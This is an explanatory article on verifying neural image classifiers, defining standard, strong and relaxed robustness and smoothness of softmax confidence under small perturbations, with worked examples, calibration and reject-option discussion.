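# Strong robustness and smoothness: keeping a neural classifier's confidence stable under small input changes

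## Confidence, small perturbations and ordinary robustness

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph, it returns a label such as "horse" and a confidence in that label. Changes to the photograph that a person would hardly notice can alter the label, the confidence or both. Suppose two classifiers each label a photograph "horse" with 98% confidence, and each keeps that label under every slight change of the pixels. One classifier's confidence never drops below 95%, but the other's falls to 28% on some altered copies, which is not far from guessing when there are ten possible classes. Ordinary robustness requires only that the label stay the same, so both classifiers have it.

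Strong robustness and smoothness are stricter than ordinary robustness. Both keep its main parts and add a condition on confidence. Strong robustness requires a confident decision to stay confident under small input changes, and smoothness limits how much the confidence may rise or fall.

### From input to label

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three per pixel in colour. It puts this list through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear functions. The last layer produces one number for each class, called the logit of that class. Logits are raw scores that can be negative or very large, and their sum is not fixed. The network's label for the image is the class with the largest logit.

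The softmax function turns the logits into shares of a whole. For a network with m classes that gives the input x the logits y_1 to y_m, Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, define the confidence in a class t as its softmax share in percent:

Conf(x, t) = 100 · exp(y_t) / (exp(y_1) + exp(y_2) + … + exp(y_m))

A classifier with the three classes horse, deer and ship might give a photograph the logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, and their sum is 58.32. Dividing each by the sum gives 93.6% for horse, 4.7% for deer and 1.7% for ship. The classifier therefore labels the photograph "horse", with a confidence of 93.6%.

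Because the exponential function is increasing, the class with the largest logit also has the largest confidence, so the label can be found without computing softmax. Only the differences between logits affect the confidences. Logits of 104, 101 and 100 would give the same 93.6%, since the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The predicted class has the largest of m confidences that sum to 100%, so its confidence is at least 100/m percent, which is 33.3% for three classes and 10% for ten.

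The formula gives a confidence for every class, including those the network does not predict. We need this because, when the input changes, we track the confidence in the class the network originally predicted, even if it now predicts a different one.

### What counts as a small change

The seed input, written x*, is the unaltered image. Another image x counts as close if its distance from x* is at most ε, the perturbation radius. Afzal and colleagues allow three measures of distance. The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes to all the numbers in the image. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the size of the largest single change. For two images of two pixels each, (1, 2) and (2, 4), the changes are 1 and 2, so the ℓ1 distance is 3, the ℓ2 distance is √5 or about 2.24, and the ℓ∞ distance is 2.

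The choice of distance measure decides which changes count as small. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, illustrates this with a handwritten 7 on which a small white dot has appeared. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the new image is at a distance of 1 from the original under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. But an ℓ∞ radius of 1 also includes all-black and all-white images, neither of which is a 7, while an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows only a few large changes. The ℓ∞ distance suits faint changes spread over the whole image.

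Radii for images are often written as fractions such as 16/255. Digital images commonly store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 brings the values into the range from 0 to 1. With the ℓ∞ distance, ε = 16/255 allows every value in the image to rise or fall independently by up to 16 steps, about 6.3% of the full range. A radius has to be read together with its distance, because the same change can have very different sizes under different distances. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If all of them shift by 16 steps, the ℓ∞ distance is about 0.063 and the ℓ2 distance is about 3.5.

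Vehicle is a language for writing down properties of neural networks. Its tutorial *Proving Neural Network Robustness* adds the practical condition that the altered image must still be valid, with every value between 0 and 1. The tutorial also notes that fewer images pass as ε grows. The larger region contains the smaller one, so any altered image that breaks the property at a small radius also breaks it at a larger one.

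### Standard robustness as a verification query

Write N(x) for the list of logits that the network N gives to x, and N̂(x) for its label. Standard robustness at the seed input x* with radius ε is then the statement

for all x: if ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, then N̂(x) = N̂(x*)

where the double bars stand for whichever distance is in use. The statement concerns one seed input. A network can satisfy it at one photograph and fail it at the next, so experimenters check many photographs and report how many pass. Nor does the statement mention the true class. A network that steadily calls a horse a deer is robust at that photograph.

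Afzal and colleagues put the statement into a general form, the verification query ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is a network, P is a condition on its inputs and Q is a condition on its outputs. The query holds if every input that satisfies P produces an output that satisfies Q. An input that satisfies P but produces an output that violates Q is a counterexample.

For the three-class photograph above, P requires x to lie within ε of x*, and Q requires horse to keep the largest logit, meaning y_1 > y_2 and y_1 > y_3. Both inequalities are linear in the logits. Verifiers, the programs that settle such queries, mostly work with linear conditions, so they handle standard robustness well. They handle conditions on confidence less easily, because those involve the exponentials in softmax.

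In practice a query is a small text file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard language for it. The file lists constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and the network itself is in a separate file. The field's annual competition, reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), uses a version of this format in which the file describes a counterexample to the property, and the verifier looks for an input that fits. For the horse photograph, the file would contain an upper and a lower bound for each pixel value, followed by the condition "y_2 ≥ y_1 or y_3 ≥ y_1". If no input fits the description, the property holds.

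### Safe, unsafe and timeout

There are too many altered images to test one by one. Within an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 33 whole-number values, which makes up to about 10^4,665 pictures. A verifier instead analyzes the whole region at once and returns one of three verdicts. "Safe" means it has proved the property for every input in the region. "Unsafe" means it has found a counterexample. "Timeout" means it reached neither result within the time allowed, so the property may or may not hold.

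In the competition, a correct proof and a correct counterexample each earn 10 points, an undecided case earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe how the organisers run the submitted input through a reference copy of the network and see whether the output violates the property. Claims of safety can't be checked this quickly, so when two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

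Afzal and colleagues ran 395 standard robustness queries on networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. Their percentages correspond to 283 safe verdicts, 62 unsafe ones and 50 timeouts. Because the timeouts leave queries unresolved, the share for which the property holds could be anywhere from 72%, if every timed-out query has a counterexample, to 84%, if none does.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two terms for how reliable a verifier is. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Neither implies the other. For example, a program that searches for counterexamples and reports "safe" whenever it finds none is complete, because it will always report "safe" when no counterexamples exist. But it is unsound, because it may have missed one.

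The reverse case, sound but incomplete, arises from approximation. Albarghouthi describes a method that computes, for each class, an interval certain to contain every score the class can receive in the region. If the intervals for two classes are 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4, the second class always scores higher, which proves that the label is constant. If they are 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.15 to 0.4, they overlap and the method is inconclusive. The label may still be constant, because the intervals can include scores that no input in the region produces. Complete methods can resolve such cases, for instance by cutting the region into smaller pieces until each yields a clear answer. But the exact problem is NP-complete, and on large networks a method that is complete in theory often runs out of time.

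Even a sound proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because the proof assumes exact numbers and the computer rounds at every step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 instead of 1. Szász and colleagues exploited this by building networks whose hidden behaviour depends on how a particular machine rounds, and these networks misled every verifier the team tested. The networks were designed to deceive, so the result does not show how often proofs about ordinary networks fail.

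### Calibration

Whether a confidence of 93.6% is justified is a separate question of calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every level p, it is right in a proportion p of the cases in which its confidence is p. For example, of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 should be correct.

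Real data seldom contain many predictions at exactly the same confidence, so the usual measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into ranges known as bins. For each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions. It then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all predictions:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |share correct − average confidence|

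A classifier makes ten predictions. Four have confidences of 65%, 65%, 75% and 75%, and three of these are correct. The other six have confidences of 85%, 85%, 90%, 90%, 95% and 95%, and four of these are correct. With bins 20 points wide, the calculation is as follows.

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–80% | 4 | 70% | 75% | 5.0 | 0.4 × 5.0 = 2.0 |
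| 80–100% | 6 | 90% | 66.7% | 23.3 | 0.6 × 23.3 = 14.0 |

The expected calibration error is 16 percentage points, most of it due to overconfidence in the upper bin. This figure depends on the choice of bins. With all ten predictions in a single bin, the average confidence is 82%, the share correct is 70% and the error falls to 12 points, because the slight underconfidence of the lower group offsets part of the overconfidence of the upper one. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) lists this sensitivity among the measure's known faults, along with the fact that a low error does not imply accuracy. For example, if seven pictures in ten show cats, a classifier that answers "cat, 70%" every time has an error of zero. Publications still commonly report the measure, according to the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026).

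Calibration is a property of a set of predictions on unperturbed inputs. It does not limit how much the confidence of any one prediction can change when its input changes slightly.

### What standard robustness leaves out

Standard robustness requires only that the same class keep the largest logit on nearby inputs. Suppose two networks both give the earlier photograph logits of 4, 1 and 0. On its worst altered copy, the first network gives 3.8, 1.1 and 0.1, which is a confidence of 91.6% in "horse". The second gives 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, a confidence of 39.1%, compared with 33.3% for an even split among three classes. Horse has the largest logit in both cases, so a verifier that checks the label returns "safe" for both networks.

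Afzal and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. It labelled a CIFAR-10 picture "horse" with 97.72% confidence, and the label did not change within a radius of 16/255. But they found a perturbed copy within that radius for which the network's confidence in "horse" was 27.85%.

Such a fall matters when the confidence is used for more than choosing the label. Guo and colleagues give the example of automated diagnosis, in which a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. If the threshold were 80%, a fall like the horse's would send a clear case to the doctor because of a change in the image that has no medical meaning. A rise in confidence could do more harm. If an equally slight change raised the confidence of a doubtful diagnosis from 45% to 99% without changing the label, the doctor would not review it.

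## Strong robustness: confident decisions must stay confident

Strong robustness sets a minimum for the network's confidence on altered images, but only where the network was confident about the seed input. It uses two thresholds in percent, τ1 for the seed input and τ2 for the altered images, with τ1 greater than τ2. Let t be the network's label for the seed input x*, and let C be its confidence in that label, Conf(x*, t). By the definition of Afzal and colleagues, the network is strongly robust at x* if

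for all x: if ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, then (N̂(x) = t and Conf(x, t) > τ2) or C < τ1

### Reading the definition

As in standard robustness, the requirement covers every image within ε of the seed input. Each must keep the label t with a confidence above τ2, unless C, the confidence on the seed input, is below τ1. Running the network once on the seed input shows whether this exception applies, for all the altered images at once. A verifier is needed only if C is at least τ1.

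Suppose τ1 is 90 and τ2 is 80, and the network labels a photograph "horse" with 95% confidence. Its confidence in "horse" must then stay above 80% on every altered copy. A photograph that starts at 99% may lose almost 19 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% may lose almost 10. Strong robustness therefore sets a minimum confidence, whereas smoothness limits the size of the drop.

τ1 must not be lower than τ2, because the seed input lies within ε of itself. If τ1 were 80 and τ2 were 90, a photograph at 85% would count as confident but fail without any change to its pixels.

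The condition on the label is redundant when τ2 is 50 or more. The confidences of all classes add up to 100%, so if t has more than 50%, no other class can have a higher confidence. The condition is necessary for any τ2 below 50. For example, with three classes at 40%, 45% and 15%, the class at 40% is above a τ2 of 30 but is not the label. Afzal and colleagues tried τ2 values of 30, 35 and 40, all of which require the condition.

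A seed input with C below τ1 is trivially safe, because it passes whatever happens around it. If τ1 is 57.5, a photograph that the network labels "horse" with 56% confidence counts as strongly robust even if the slightest change turns it into a "deer". A high pass rate can therefore mean either that the network's confidence is stable or that it was low to begin with. In tests by Afzal and colleagues, all the handwritten digits were trivially safe at a τ1 of 57.5, and the team had to lower the threshold to 22 to learn anything about them.

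### A ship at 96% and at 22%

The main published example comes from a network with seven layers and about 62,000 activation units, trained to resist altered images. It labelled a CIFAR-10 picture "ship" with 96.17% confidence. Afzal and colleagues found an altered copy, within an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, that the network still labelled "ship" but with only 22.21% confidence. The other nine classes shared the remaining 77.79%, and none of them reached 22.21%.

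The picture satisfies standard robustness, since no copy within the radius gets another label. It fails strong robustness with a τ2 of 30, the paper's value for this example. This one copy is a counterexample for every τ2 from 22.21 upwards, provided that τ1 is no higher than 96.17. The horse that fell from 97.72% to 27.85% also fails at 30. *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, also shows a deer that falls from 93.87% to 27.46%. The authors selected these pictures as illustrations, so the pictures prove that such falls occur in a network trained for robustness, but not that they are common.

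### Relaxed robustness

Afzal and colleagues also adjust standard robustness in the opposite direction. Under relaxed robustness, a changed label counts against the network only if the network is confident in the new label:

for all x: if ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, then N̂(x) = N̂(x*) or Conf(x, N̂(x)) < τ

This formula uses the network's confidence in the label it assigns to the altered image, whereas strong robustness uses its confidence in the seed input's label. A label change violates the formula only if the network's confidence in the new label is at least τ. With ten classes, the assigned label always has at least 10% confidence, so a τ of 10 or less allows no label changes and the property is the same as standard robustness. At a τ of 80, the network may change its label as long as its confidence in the new one is below 80%.

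The network from the ship example labelled another picture "horse" with 85.64% confidence, followed by "dog" at 9.36%. Standard robustness fails for this picture because the network labels a copy within 16/255 "deer" at 24.13%, just ahead of "horse" at 20.42%. But the verifier proved relaxed robustness at a threshold of 80%, so no mislabelled copy within that radius reaches 80% confidence. The result was similar for an aeroplane picture classified with 88.87% confidence, where the network labelled one copy "automobile" at 22.13%, just ahead of "airplane" at 21.42%.

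Some networks make confident errors instead. One network for German traffic signs correctly classified an 80 km/h limit sign with 100% confidence. After a change of at most 5/255 to the image, it classified the sign as a 120 km/h limit with 99.99% confidence. It also classified a right-of-way sign correctly with 100% confidence, but classified the changed image as a warning of ice or snow with 98.19% confidence.

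The table compares three of these altered copies under the three properties, with τ = 80, τ1 = 57.5 and τ2 = 30.

| Seed input | Altered copy | Standard | Relaxed | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship, 96.17% | Ship, 22.21% | allowed | allowed | violation |
| Horse, 85.64% | Deer, 24.13% | violation | allowed | violation |
| 80 km/h, 100% | 120 km/h, 99.99% | violation | violation | violation |

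For seed inputs with C of at least τ1, strong robustness implies standard robustness because it also requires the label to stay the same. Standard robustness in turn implies relaxed robustness because it rules out all label changes, including confident ones. Below τ1, strong robustness implies neither of the others.

### An earlier definition without a premise

A simpler version of strong robustness came from research on training. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, presented a system that trains networks to meet logical conditions. One of their conditions required every valid image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 of a training image to give that image's true class a high probability. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, named it strong classification robustness. With y for the true class and η for a threshold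 between 0 and 1, it is

for all x: if ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, then Conf(x, y) > 100η

Both groups set η to 0.52. Fischer and colleagues write the condition with the logarithm of the probability, but that logarithm is never above 0, so 0.52 makes sense only as a threshold on the probability itself. Casadio and colleagues read it this way.

They recommend an η above 0.5 because a class with more than half of the total must be the label. A network that satisfies strong robustness then also labels every nearby image correctly, which makes a separate label condition redundant. With an η of 0.4, the true class could have 42% and still lose to another class at 50%, and the formula has no label condition to rule this out. Casadio and colleagues trace the omission to DL2, which turns each condition into a measure of error that training can reduce step by step. In their view, "has the largest score" can't be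 turned into such a measure. But Fischer and colleagues do express that condition in their system, by requiring the class to have a higher probability than each of the others.

One difference between strong robustness and the older condition, strong classification robustness, is that strong robustness uses the class the network predicted, while the older condition uses the true class. A network that labels a photograph of a horse "deer" with 99% confidence, and does the same on every altered copy, is strongly robust at that photograph but fails the older condition even on the original. Casadio and colleagues consider this a fault of the older condition because it mixes accuracy with stability. They would prefer to compare the network's output on the altered input with its output on the seed input. Afzal and colleagues do this, which is easy in verification because the seed input is fixed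 and one run of the network gives its label.

The older condition also has no premise about the seed input, so it applies to doubtful images too. Casadio and colleagues describe a digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. A slight change to the image lowers this to 49%, and the label becomes 9. The network fails the condition even though its output has barely changed. They argue that requiring the label to stay the same makes sense only if the region around the image contains no boundary between classes, and that the requirement can contradict itself near such a boundary. If a 7 and a 9 are so alike that their regions overlap, the network would have to give each class more than half of its confidence for any image in the overlap. They therefore advise avoiding the condition where possible.

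Strong robustness avoids the contradiction if the network's confidence in at least one of the two digits is below τ1. But if the network is confident about both, no output on the overlap can satisfy the property for both seed inputs.

Afzal and colleagues describe the older condition as a limit on the class's logit rather than its confidence. Casadio and colleagues' definition assumes softmax outputs, but their verifier could not handle softmax, so they tested networks that gave raw scores between −100 and 100. A raw score has no fixed meaning across networks, and a class can keep its score while another class overtakes it. A percentage doesn't have this problem, and people who run classifiers already set thresholds in percent.

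### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Many classifiers don't decide every case. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) covers models that estimate their confidence in each prediction and abstain when they are likely to be wrong. It traces the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. A person often decides those cases instead. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) describe this arrangement for two-class problems such as fraud detection, medical triage and content moderation. The system accepts cases with very high scores, dismisses those with very low scores and sends the rest to reviewers.

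With more than two classes, the simplest rule is to act on a label if its confidence is at least a review threshold r and otherwise send the input to a person. Relaxed robustness with τ = r then guarantees that any copy within ε that gets a different label goes to a person, so the system never acts on the changed label. Strong robustness with τ2 = r guarantees that a decision with a confidence of at least τ1 never goes to a person because of a change within ε.

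If r is 80, every decision below 80% confidence goes to a reviewer. The horse classified as a "deer" at 24.13% is reviewed, and the reviewer will see a horse. The 80 km/h sign classified as a 120 km/h sign at 99.99% is not reviewed, so the system acts on the error. Afzal and colleagues also note that a user might check a low-confidence decision but has no reason to check this one. The ship at 22.21% goes to a reviewer too, although the label was right and the system would have acted on the original picture. A failure of relaxed robustness can therefore let confident errors through, while a failure of strong robustness can fill the review queue with decisions that needed no review. The thresholds should be chosen with r in mind, because a τ2 of 30 guarantees little to an operator who sends everything below 80% to a reviewer.

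When reviewers can take only a fixed number of cases, an unnecessary review displaces the review of a case that was really in doubt. Muric and Minton calculate what a review is worth if the scores are calibrated and the reviewer is always right. For a case with probability p of belonging to the positive class, the better automatic decision is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), so a review prevents that many errors on average. A hundred reviews of cases at 0.96 prevent four errors on average, and a hundred at 0.60 prevent forty. If a meaningless change moves a transaction from 0.96 to 0.60, its review therefore appears ten times as valuable as it is.

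Reviewers also make mistakes. Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most earlier methods for assigning cases to experts assume each expert's reliability is fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases make it vary over time. If extra cases tire reviewers, the quality of their other reviews may also fall.

In some settings, the delay caused by a rejection is itself harmful. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. The rejection may leave the car without a clear response, and someone has to step in. They mainly criticize earlier research on classifiers with a reject option for letting classifiers reject altered images without penalty. The usual measure in that research, robust error with detection, counts an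 error if the classifier gets the clean image wrong, or if it accepts some altered copy and gives it a wrong label. This is close to relaxed robustness, except that it uses the true label.

A classifier can score well on such a measure by rejecting almost every altered input. Chen and colleagues examined a defence called CCAT on handwritten digits. It rejected only 1.82% of the clean test images, and its accuracy on the usual measure was 75.50% for changes of up to 0.4 in ℓ∞ distance. But for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected at least one copy in which no pixel differed by more than 0.02, about five brightness steps out of 255. CCAT would therefore fail a standard like strong robustness on nearly every digit.

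These figures describe the worst copy within the radius, which ordinary noise seldom produces. When Casadio and colleagues drew altered images at random, more than 98% satisfied strong classification robustness. They call this figure deceptive because random sampling misses the copies that a deliberate search would find. But the random figure is more useful for estimating how many extra cases ordinary noise will send to reviewers. The case for strong robustness is stronger where somebody gains from altering the inputs. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes two such attacks on systems that learn which expert should handle a case. One sends cases to less accurate experts, and the other sends them to an associate of the attacker who earns money from each one.

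### Should confidence fall when the image gets worse?

A classifier should become less confident as its evidence gets worse. If fog hides most of a road sign, 95% confidence is too high, and a network that drops to 40% and requests help is working correctly. Strong robustness appears to penalise this drop in confidence.

The usual reply is that ε should cover only changes that leave the evidence intact. A person looking at the altered ship has as much reason as before to call it a ship, so a 74-point drop in confidence is unjustified. Fog that hides a sign changes the image by far more than a few brightness steps, so strong robustness with a small ε doesn't restrict the network's confidence on the foggy image.

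A small change to an image does not always leave the evidence for its label intact. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined altered images that a verifier had reported as violations of standard robustness and asked whether the new label was defensible. In one example, the changes had made a handwritten 0 look like a 6. To judge thousands of images, they had other classifiers vote, nine for digits and thirteen for CIFAR-10 pictures, and accepted any label that about 30% of them chose. They then checked two networks by hand at a radius of 0.03, or about 8/255.

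| Network | Violations reported | New label defensible, by vote | New label defensible, after hand check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The counts after the hand check are calculated from the corrections listed in the paper, which gives its own rate of 12.86% for the digits. Either way, roughly nine in ten of these violations were real errors, which supports the reply at this radius. But the test counted only images in which a second label had become defensible. It did not count cases where a change weakens the evidence for a ship without making the picture look like anything else. The radius in the ship example is also about twice as large as the one tested here.

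Another objection is that an altered image may deserve review because someone has altered it. Much of the research that Chen and colleagues criticise follows this reasoning and counts any rejection of an altered image as correct. This makes sense when operators expect attacks and have reviewers to spare. But a reviewer can't tell from low confidence alone that someone has tampered with the image, and cameras and file compression also change pixels slightly.

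Chen and colleagues propose a compromise in which the penalty for a rejection depends on the size of the change. The penalty is highest for a clean image and never rises as the change grows. In one version, the penalty is (1 − r/ε)^k for a change of size r, where the exponent k sets how fast it falls. With k = 1 and ε = 16/255, the penalty is 0.75 after a change of 4/255 and 0.25 after a change of 12/255. In a simpler version, the penalty is 1 up to some inner radius and 0 beyond it. This resembles requiring strong robustness within the inner radius and relaxed robustness from there to ε, so the network must remain confident under the smallest changes, may lose confidence under larger ones, and must never be confidently wrong.

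They also prove that this combination can be easier to achieve than standard robustness over the whole radius. Suppose a two-class classifier labels a photograph correctly everywhere within 10/255, so the boundary between the classes is at least that far away. A modified version rejects every image within 6/255 of the boundary. A change of less than 4/255 can't move the photograph into this rejected band, so the modified classifier still accepts it with the right label. A change of less than 16/255 may move it into the band or across the boundary, but not out the other side of the band, so the modified classifier never accepts it with a wrong label. Correct labels within 10/255 are therefore enough to prevent confident errors up to 16/255. A wider band would protect against larger changes but would also reject more images after very small ones.

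The construction requires the exact distance from each image to the boundary, and finding that distance is as hard as proving standard robustness. It also doesn't set the inner radius, so someone still has to look at altered images and decide how large a change can be before it weakens the evidence.

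## Smoothness: a limit on how far confidence may move

Strong robustness sets a minimum for confidence but no maximum, and it requires nothing where the network is in doubt about the seed input. Smoothness limits movement in both directions and applies to every seed input. With t for the network's label at the seed input x*, and C for its confidence in that label, Afzal and colleagues require that

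for all x: if ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, then |Conf(x, t) − C| < τ

The quantity between the bars on the right is the confidence drift, in percentage points. Running the network once on the seed input gives C, which fixes the bounds. Conf(x, t) must stay above C − τ and below C + τ. If C is 70 and τ is 10, the confidence in the original label must stay between 60% and 80% on every altered copy.

Often only one of the bounds matters. If C is 95 and τ is 10, the upper bound is 105%, which no confidence can reach, so only a fall in confidence can violate the property. If τ is at least as large as both C and 100 − C, nothing can violate it. For example, a τ of 50 rules out nothing for a seed input with 50% confidence, but it still rules out a fall to 45% for one with 95% confidence.

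The formula uses only the confidence in class t and has no condition on the label. Confidence can shift among the other classes without affecting the drift. For example, if t is horse and a photograph goes from 70% horse, 20% deer and 10% ship to 70% horse, 10% deer and 20% ship, the drift is zero.

### Why a rise counts as a violation

Afzal and colleagues illustrate the property with a CIFAR-10 picture that a network labelled "truck" with 51.04% confidence. Within an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, they found one altered copy with 96.57% confidence in "truck" and another with 3.7%. Confidence rose by 45.53 points in the first and fell by 47.34 in the second, so the picture fails smoothness for every τ up to 47.34. An aeroplane picture at 51.18% gave similar results, with copies at 95.39% and 5.15%. The network has about 49,000 activation units, and its developers trained it to resist altered images.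 Its file name, cifar10-2-255, suggests that they used changes of up to 2/255, an eighth of the radius in the example, so its confidence may be much steadier under the changes used in training.

The fall to 3.7% also violates standard robustness, because with ten classes the assigned label always has at least 10% confidence. The rise to 96.57% violates none of the other properties. The label stays "truck", which satisfies standard and relaxed robustness. The picture trivially satisfies strong robustness with a τ1 of 57.5, and a lower τ1 would still allow the rise because strong robustness sets no upper limit on confidence.

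A rise in confidence can keep a doubtful case from review, as with the diagnosis that went from 45% to 99%. If the review threshold is 80%, the original truck picture goes to a reviewer but the copy at 96.57% does not. Smoothness with a τ of 10 would prevent this for the truck. Confidence in "truck" would stay between 41.04% and 61.04%, which leaves less than 58.96% for any other class. Every copy would therefore stay below 80% and go to the reviewer.

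Rises in confidence also matter for a reason that doesn't depend on reviewers. A rise from one image to another is a fall in the opposite direction, and which image counts as the original is often an accident. Distance is symmetric, so the original picture lies within 16/255 of the copy with 96.57% confidence. If the camera had recorded that copy instead, it would have been the seed input, and the original would have been an altered version with confidence 45.53 points lower. With a τ1 of 90 and a τ2 of 80, this is a failure of strong robustness.

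An operator who worries only about falls in confidence can keep the lower bound and drop the upper one. The minimum confidence then depends on the classifier's original confidence on each seed input, whereas τ2 in strong robustness is the same for every seed input.

### An older condition on raw scores

The idea of limiting how far the output moves, instead of forbidding a change of label, goes back at least to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. Their condition at a seed input x* is

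for all x: if ‖x − x*‖ < ε, then |y_i(x) − y_i(x*)| < β for every class i

where y_i(x) is the raw score that the network gives class i and β is the tolerance. Katz and colleagues call these scores confidences, but they don't apply softmax. Their condition also covers every class, while smoothness covers only the predicted one. The choice of raw scores makes a difference when all of them move together. If a change to the photograph added 5 to every logit, all the confidences would stay the same and the drift would be zero, but the condition would fail for any β up to 5.

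Katz and colleagues prefer this condition because standard robustness requires someone to choose an acceptable radius for each input. An input deep inside one class's region should keep its label over a large radius, but even a tiny radius may be acceptable for an input close to the boundary between two classes. A limit on score movement lets the label change as long as the scores barely move. The doubtful 7 that became a 9 when its confidence fell from 51% to 49% would pass if its raw scores moved by less than β. Katz and colleagues therefore suggest that a single radius and a single tolerance might work for all inputs, although they leave open how to choose them.

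This argument is weaker where the label triggers an action. The networks that Katz and colleagues checked belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. As Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019) explain in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, each network takes the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. When two scores are nearly tied, the network rates both options as about equally good, so either may be acceptable on its own. But an aircraft that receives "strong left" at one moment and "strong right" at the next could end up making neither turn.

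Katz and colleagues checked their condition by using their verifier, Reluplex, to search within the radius for an input that moves some score by β or more. Each of the five scores needs its own search, and the searches can run one after another or on five machines at once. The team tested five arbitrary inputs to one network of 300 hidden nodes, all with a radius of 0.018. Each cell gives the result, then the run time in seconds on five machines and on one.

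| Input | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails (5 / 5) | fails (785 / 7,548) | holds (9,145 / 38,161) |
| 2 | holds (277 / 1,272) | holds (248 / 989) | holds (191 / 747) |
| 3 | holds (103 / 460) | holds (134 / 480) | holds (93 / 400) |
| 4 | fails (17 / 17) | holds (249 / 774) | holds (132 / 512) |
| 5 | holds (333 / 1,479) | holds (259 / 1,115) | holds (230 / 934) |

Each row gives a range for the largest movement of any score. It lies between 0.02 and 0.03 at input 1, between 0.01 and 0.02 at input 4, and below 0.01 at the other three. The slowest query took more than ten hours on one machine, probably because the largest movement at input 1 is close to 0.03, which leaves the verifier little margin. With a tolerance of 0.02, five machines found the counterexample for input 1 almost ten times as fast as one. A speedup of more than fivefold is possible because the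 search can stop as soon as any machine finds a violation, while a single machine may first spend hours on scores that never move far enough. Five inputs are too few to judge how stable the network is, but the results show that a verifier could settle such queries for a network of this size in 2017.

A tolerance that suits one input can be far too loose for another. Ren and colleagues calculated the exact range of a score with quantifier elimination, a method that turns a statement about all inputs in a region into a plain inequality about the output. At one input to an ACAS Xu network, with a radius of 0.01, the "clear of conflict" score moves by at most 0.00000651. A tolerance of 0.01 would be about 1,500 times larger. The method can also find the largest safe radius for a given limit on the score's movement. For a limit of 0.000003, it found a radius of about 0.0046 in 4.5 seconds. However,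 with a radius of 0.01, the exact range calculation finished within the two-hour limit at only one of the five inputs they tried, and with 0.025 it finished at none.

### Output-distance and Lipschitz robustness

Casadio and colleagues state the same idea in a more general form. Write f(x) for the network's whole output, whether raw scores or confidences. Then the requirement is

for all x: if ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ ≤ β

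where the bars on the right can stand for any suitable distance between outputs. They call this standard robustness, but since that name already belongs to the unchanged label, output-distance robustness is clearer. If f(x) is the list of raw scores and the distance is the largest difference in any score, this is the condition of Katz and colleagues, apart from the strictness of the inequalities. If f(x) is the single number Conf(x, t), it is smoothness.

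Their second version makes the permitted movement proportional to the size of the change. For a constant L, Lipschitz robustness requires that

for all x: if ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x*‖

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies output-distance robustness with β = L · ε. Any x within the radius satisfies ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, so the output changes from its value at x* by at most L · ‖x − x*‖ ≤ L · ε. With L = 2 and ε = 0.05, it changes by at most 0.1 anywhere in the region.

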